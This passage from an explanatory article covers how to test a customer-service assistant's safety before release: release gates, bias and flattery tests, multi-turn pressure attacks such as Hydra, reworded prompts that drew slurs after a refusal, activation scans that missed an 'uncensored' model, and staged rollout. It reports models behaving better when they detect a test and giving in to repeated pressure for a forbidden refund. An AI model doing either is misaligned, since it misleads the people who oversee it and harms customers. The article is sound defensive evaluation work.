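| Bias between groups | Sometimes | Each reply may look acceptable until someone compares it with another customer's |
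| Flattery | Only with a test for it | An agreeable reply breaks no rule about dangerous content |
| Failures in long conversations | Often not | Many suites send one message and stop |
| Misuse of tools | Not if the gate tests the model alone | The harm lies in the action, such as a refund, and not in the text |
| Rare failures | Seldom | The test is too small |
| Traits unrelated to the prompts | Only by luck | Nobody knows which question would reveal them |
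| Overfitting to a fixed suite | No | The score improves as the problem gets worse |

Bias tests usually compare paired messages. The shop could send the same complaint under two customers' names and compare how often each gets a replacement. If the true rates were 90% and 85%, detecting the difference with the same statistical standards would take about 690 messages under each name. A gate with ten pairs might catch an insult but would almost certainly miss that difference. Promptfoo has bias plugins for age, disability, gender and race, but its sycophancy plugins cover finance and medicine, so a team that wants to know whether its assistant gives in to customers about refunds would have to write that test itself. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a good reason to do so.

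Small risks can accumulate over a long conversation. If a model had a 2% chance of agreeing to a forbidden refund each time a customer pressed for one, and each attempt were independent, it would agree at least once with about 45% of customers who asked thirty times. A test with one message per customer would report 2%. For such cases, Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* recommends Hydra, a strategy that changes its approach during a conversation with the assistant and stores what worked in earlier conversations. Hydra isn't one of the three default strategies.

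An assistant that uses tools needs to be tested as a complete system. Promptfoo advises users to leave out Promptfoo's security and access-control plugins when testing a bare model, because a model on its own has no customer database to break into, but the shop's assistant does have one. If the gate tests the weights before an engineer connects them to the payment system, it cannot detect whether the assistant can send a refund to the wrong person.

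Some models can distinguish tests from real conversations and behave better in the tests, which would make them look safer than they are in any automated safety test.

### Requests just outside the suite

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, examined how well a standard benchmark tests developers' own safety claims. They collected 56 claims from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test 29 of these by sending prompts to the models. They searched 97 SORRY-Bench prompts on self-harm, violence and bias and found relevant ones for only 17 of the 29 claims, which shows that a benchmark can cover the same topic as a safety claim without testing that claim.

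Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then made 1,836 variations and tested both models on them. Claude Opus 4.8 had refused to list slurs against Black people, but it listed slurs against Asian Americans when a variation asked for those instead, and did so again in four repeat runs. A fixed test suite containing only the first request would have recorded a correct refusal every month.

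Such failures were much rarer than the classifiers indicated. The classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to have refused the original prompt and complied with the variation. People checked these cases and confirmed that the new prompt was still harmful and the reply complied in only 19 of them (6%), or about one in 200 of the 3,672 replies to variations. They checked only the flagged cases, so the true number could be higher. Even so, the 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims for which refusal was the right test.

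In the study, the original prompts missed real failures, and automatic scoring of the reworded prompts reported many failures that weren't real. A team that added thousands of reworded prompts to its gate without having anyone read the results would miss fewer real failures but report more false ones.

A hidden set of test requests, which engineers never look at while improving the model, can make overfitting easier to spot. If the model's score rises on the visible set but not on the hidden one, it has probably overfitted to the visible requests. Once an engineer has used a hidden request to fix something, that request belongs in the visible set.

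### Whether a gate is worth having

Engineers value automated release tests because they take little effort to run and are repeatable. OpenAI describes them as a way to catch regressions before release, and says they suit concrete behaviour such as business rules and tool calls. Once a shop has fixed a bug that gave a customer's address to a stranger, it can test for that bug every month with almost no effort, whereas a person checking forty old bugs by hand would soon start skipping some.

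Critics don't usually dispute this, but they object to treating a pass as proof of safety. Even toolmakers share this concern. *Red teaming*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, recommends keeping successful attacks as a regression suite but warns that a pass is "evidence, not a guarantee".

Automated safety tests are best at catching known faults, because someone already knows the request and the correct reply. A pass is only weak evidence that a model has no new faults, and the arithmetic suggests this remains true for any test size a small company is likely to use.

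A more serious criticism is that a gate can make a company less careful. An engineer who would once have read fifty replies may read none if the dashboard shows a pass. The company is at fault for using the gate this way, but automation is likely to have this effect, so people should still routinely read some replies. The shop is still clearly better off with a gate. A false alarm normally just delays the new model while the old one keeps answering customers, but someone could be hurt if the gate fails to detect a loss of refusals. The shop should favour strict thresholds, except when the old model has a dangerous fault that the new one fixes.

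### Data audits and activation scans

An audit of the preference pairs before training can find problems, such as a brand name that is much more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and so narrow down what to test. It can't replace the tests, because it can miss a slight tendency spread across thousands of pairs.

Activation scans examine a model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of its replies. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner called AMS. It uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device or a birdhouse at home. AMS records the activations in a middle layer at the end of each prompt, then measures the separation between the harmful and harmless prompts in standard deviations. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, and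 one below 2 is a critical failure. AMS repeats the test for attempts to override the model's instructions and for requests that a model should refuse. The full scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a powerful processor, whereas Messenger estimates 30 to 60 minutes for the HarmBench benchmark and hours or days for human testers.

Messenger scanned 14 models and also gave each one 20 harmful requests. Some of the results were:

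| Model | Separation | Scan result | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | Critical | 75% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, chat version | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B with refusals removed | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |

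When Messenger tested each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, the scan agreed with the model's label 10 times, or 71%. Two of the four disagreements may be due to wrong labels. The Mistral model, for example, was labelled safety-trained but complied with almost everything. In the other two, the scan missed the altered Gemma model and DarkIdol. A second check, which compares the activations with those of a clean copy, caught the Gemma model but not DarkIdol.

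DarkIdol is the most relevant case for a preference-tuning pipeline. Its developer changed how the model replied without much changing its internal representation of harmful requests. Messenger doesn't know how, but lists DPO on pairs that favour harmful answers as one possibility. If that is the explanation, the scan could miss damage caused by bad preference pairs.

The scores are also imprecise. For 26 of the 42 measurements, the range of uncertainty included the pass mark. Messenger advises against using the scan as the only gate and recommends testing the replies of any model that passes. The scan would be more useful to the shop when choosing a starting model, because it could detect in under a minute that someone had stripped the safety training out of a download. It would probably miss a modest loss of refusals in the shop's own monthly model.

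### Expert testing and staged release

Expert testers can notice an odd reply and follow it up, which a fixed suite can't do. OpenAI's *Red teaming* distinguishes routine tests, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, from adversarial testing, and says that mature programmes often use both. The shop could start without a specialist firm by having one of its support agents spend an afternoon pretending to be a series of persistent customers. She would probably try things that no engineer had thought of. Her findings would be hard to compare from month to month, so the engineers should turn each confirmed fault into a test. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some of its testers felt uneasy about it, so the engineers should also agree beforehand that the agent's objections can stop a release.

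Staged release tests the model on real messages. The *Risk-based test framework* suggests starting with a shadow run, in which the new model answers live messages but only staff see its replies. If the shop did this for a month with all 20,000 messages, a failure that affects one message in 10,000 would have an 86% chance of occurring at least once, but someone would still have to notice it among the 20,000 replies. A shadow run also tests long conversations poorly, because the customer's next message responds to what the old model said.

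The next stage is a limited rollout. The shop might give the new model to 5% of customers and decide in advance what would stop the rollout, such as a single leaked address or a clear rise in false refund promises. A month at 5% covers only 1,000 messages, so it would detect the one-in-10,000 failure no better than a gate of that size. The rollout mainly reduces how many customers meet a fault before the shop finds it. Customer ratings shouldn't be the main measure, since customers can give high ratings to false promises.

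After the full release, staff need to keep monitoring the assistant, for example for a sudden change in the refusal rate, and rerun some of the tests on the live version. The shop must also be able to switch back quickly to the last accepted model, so it needs to keep that model, its system message and its settings together and ready to run, and check that a hosting company isn't about to retire the model.
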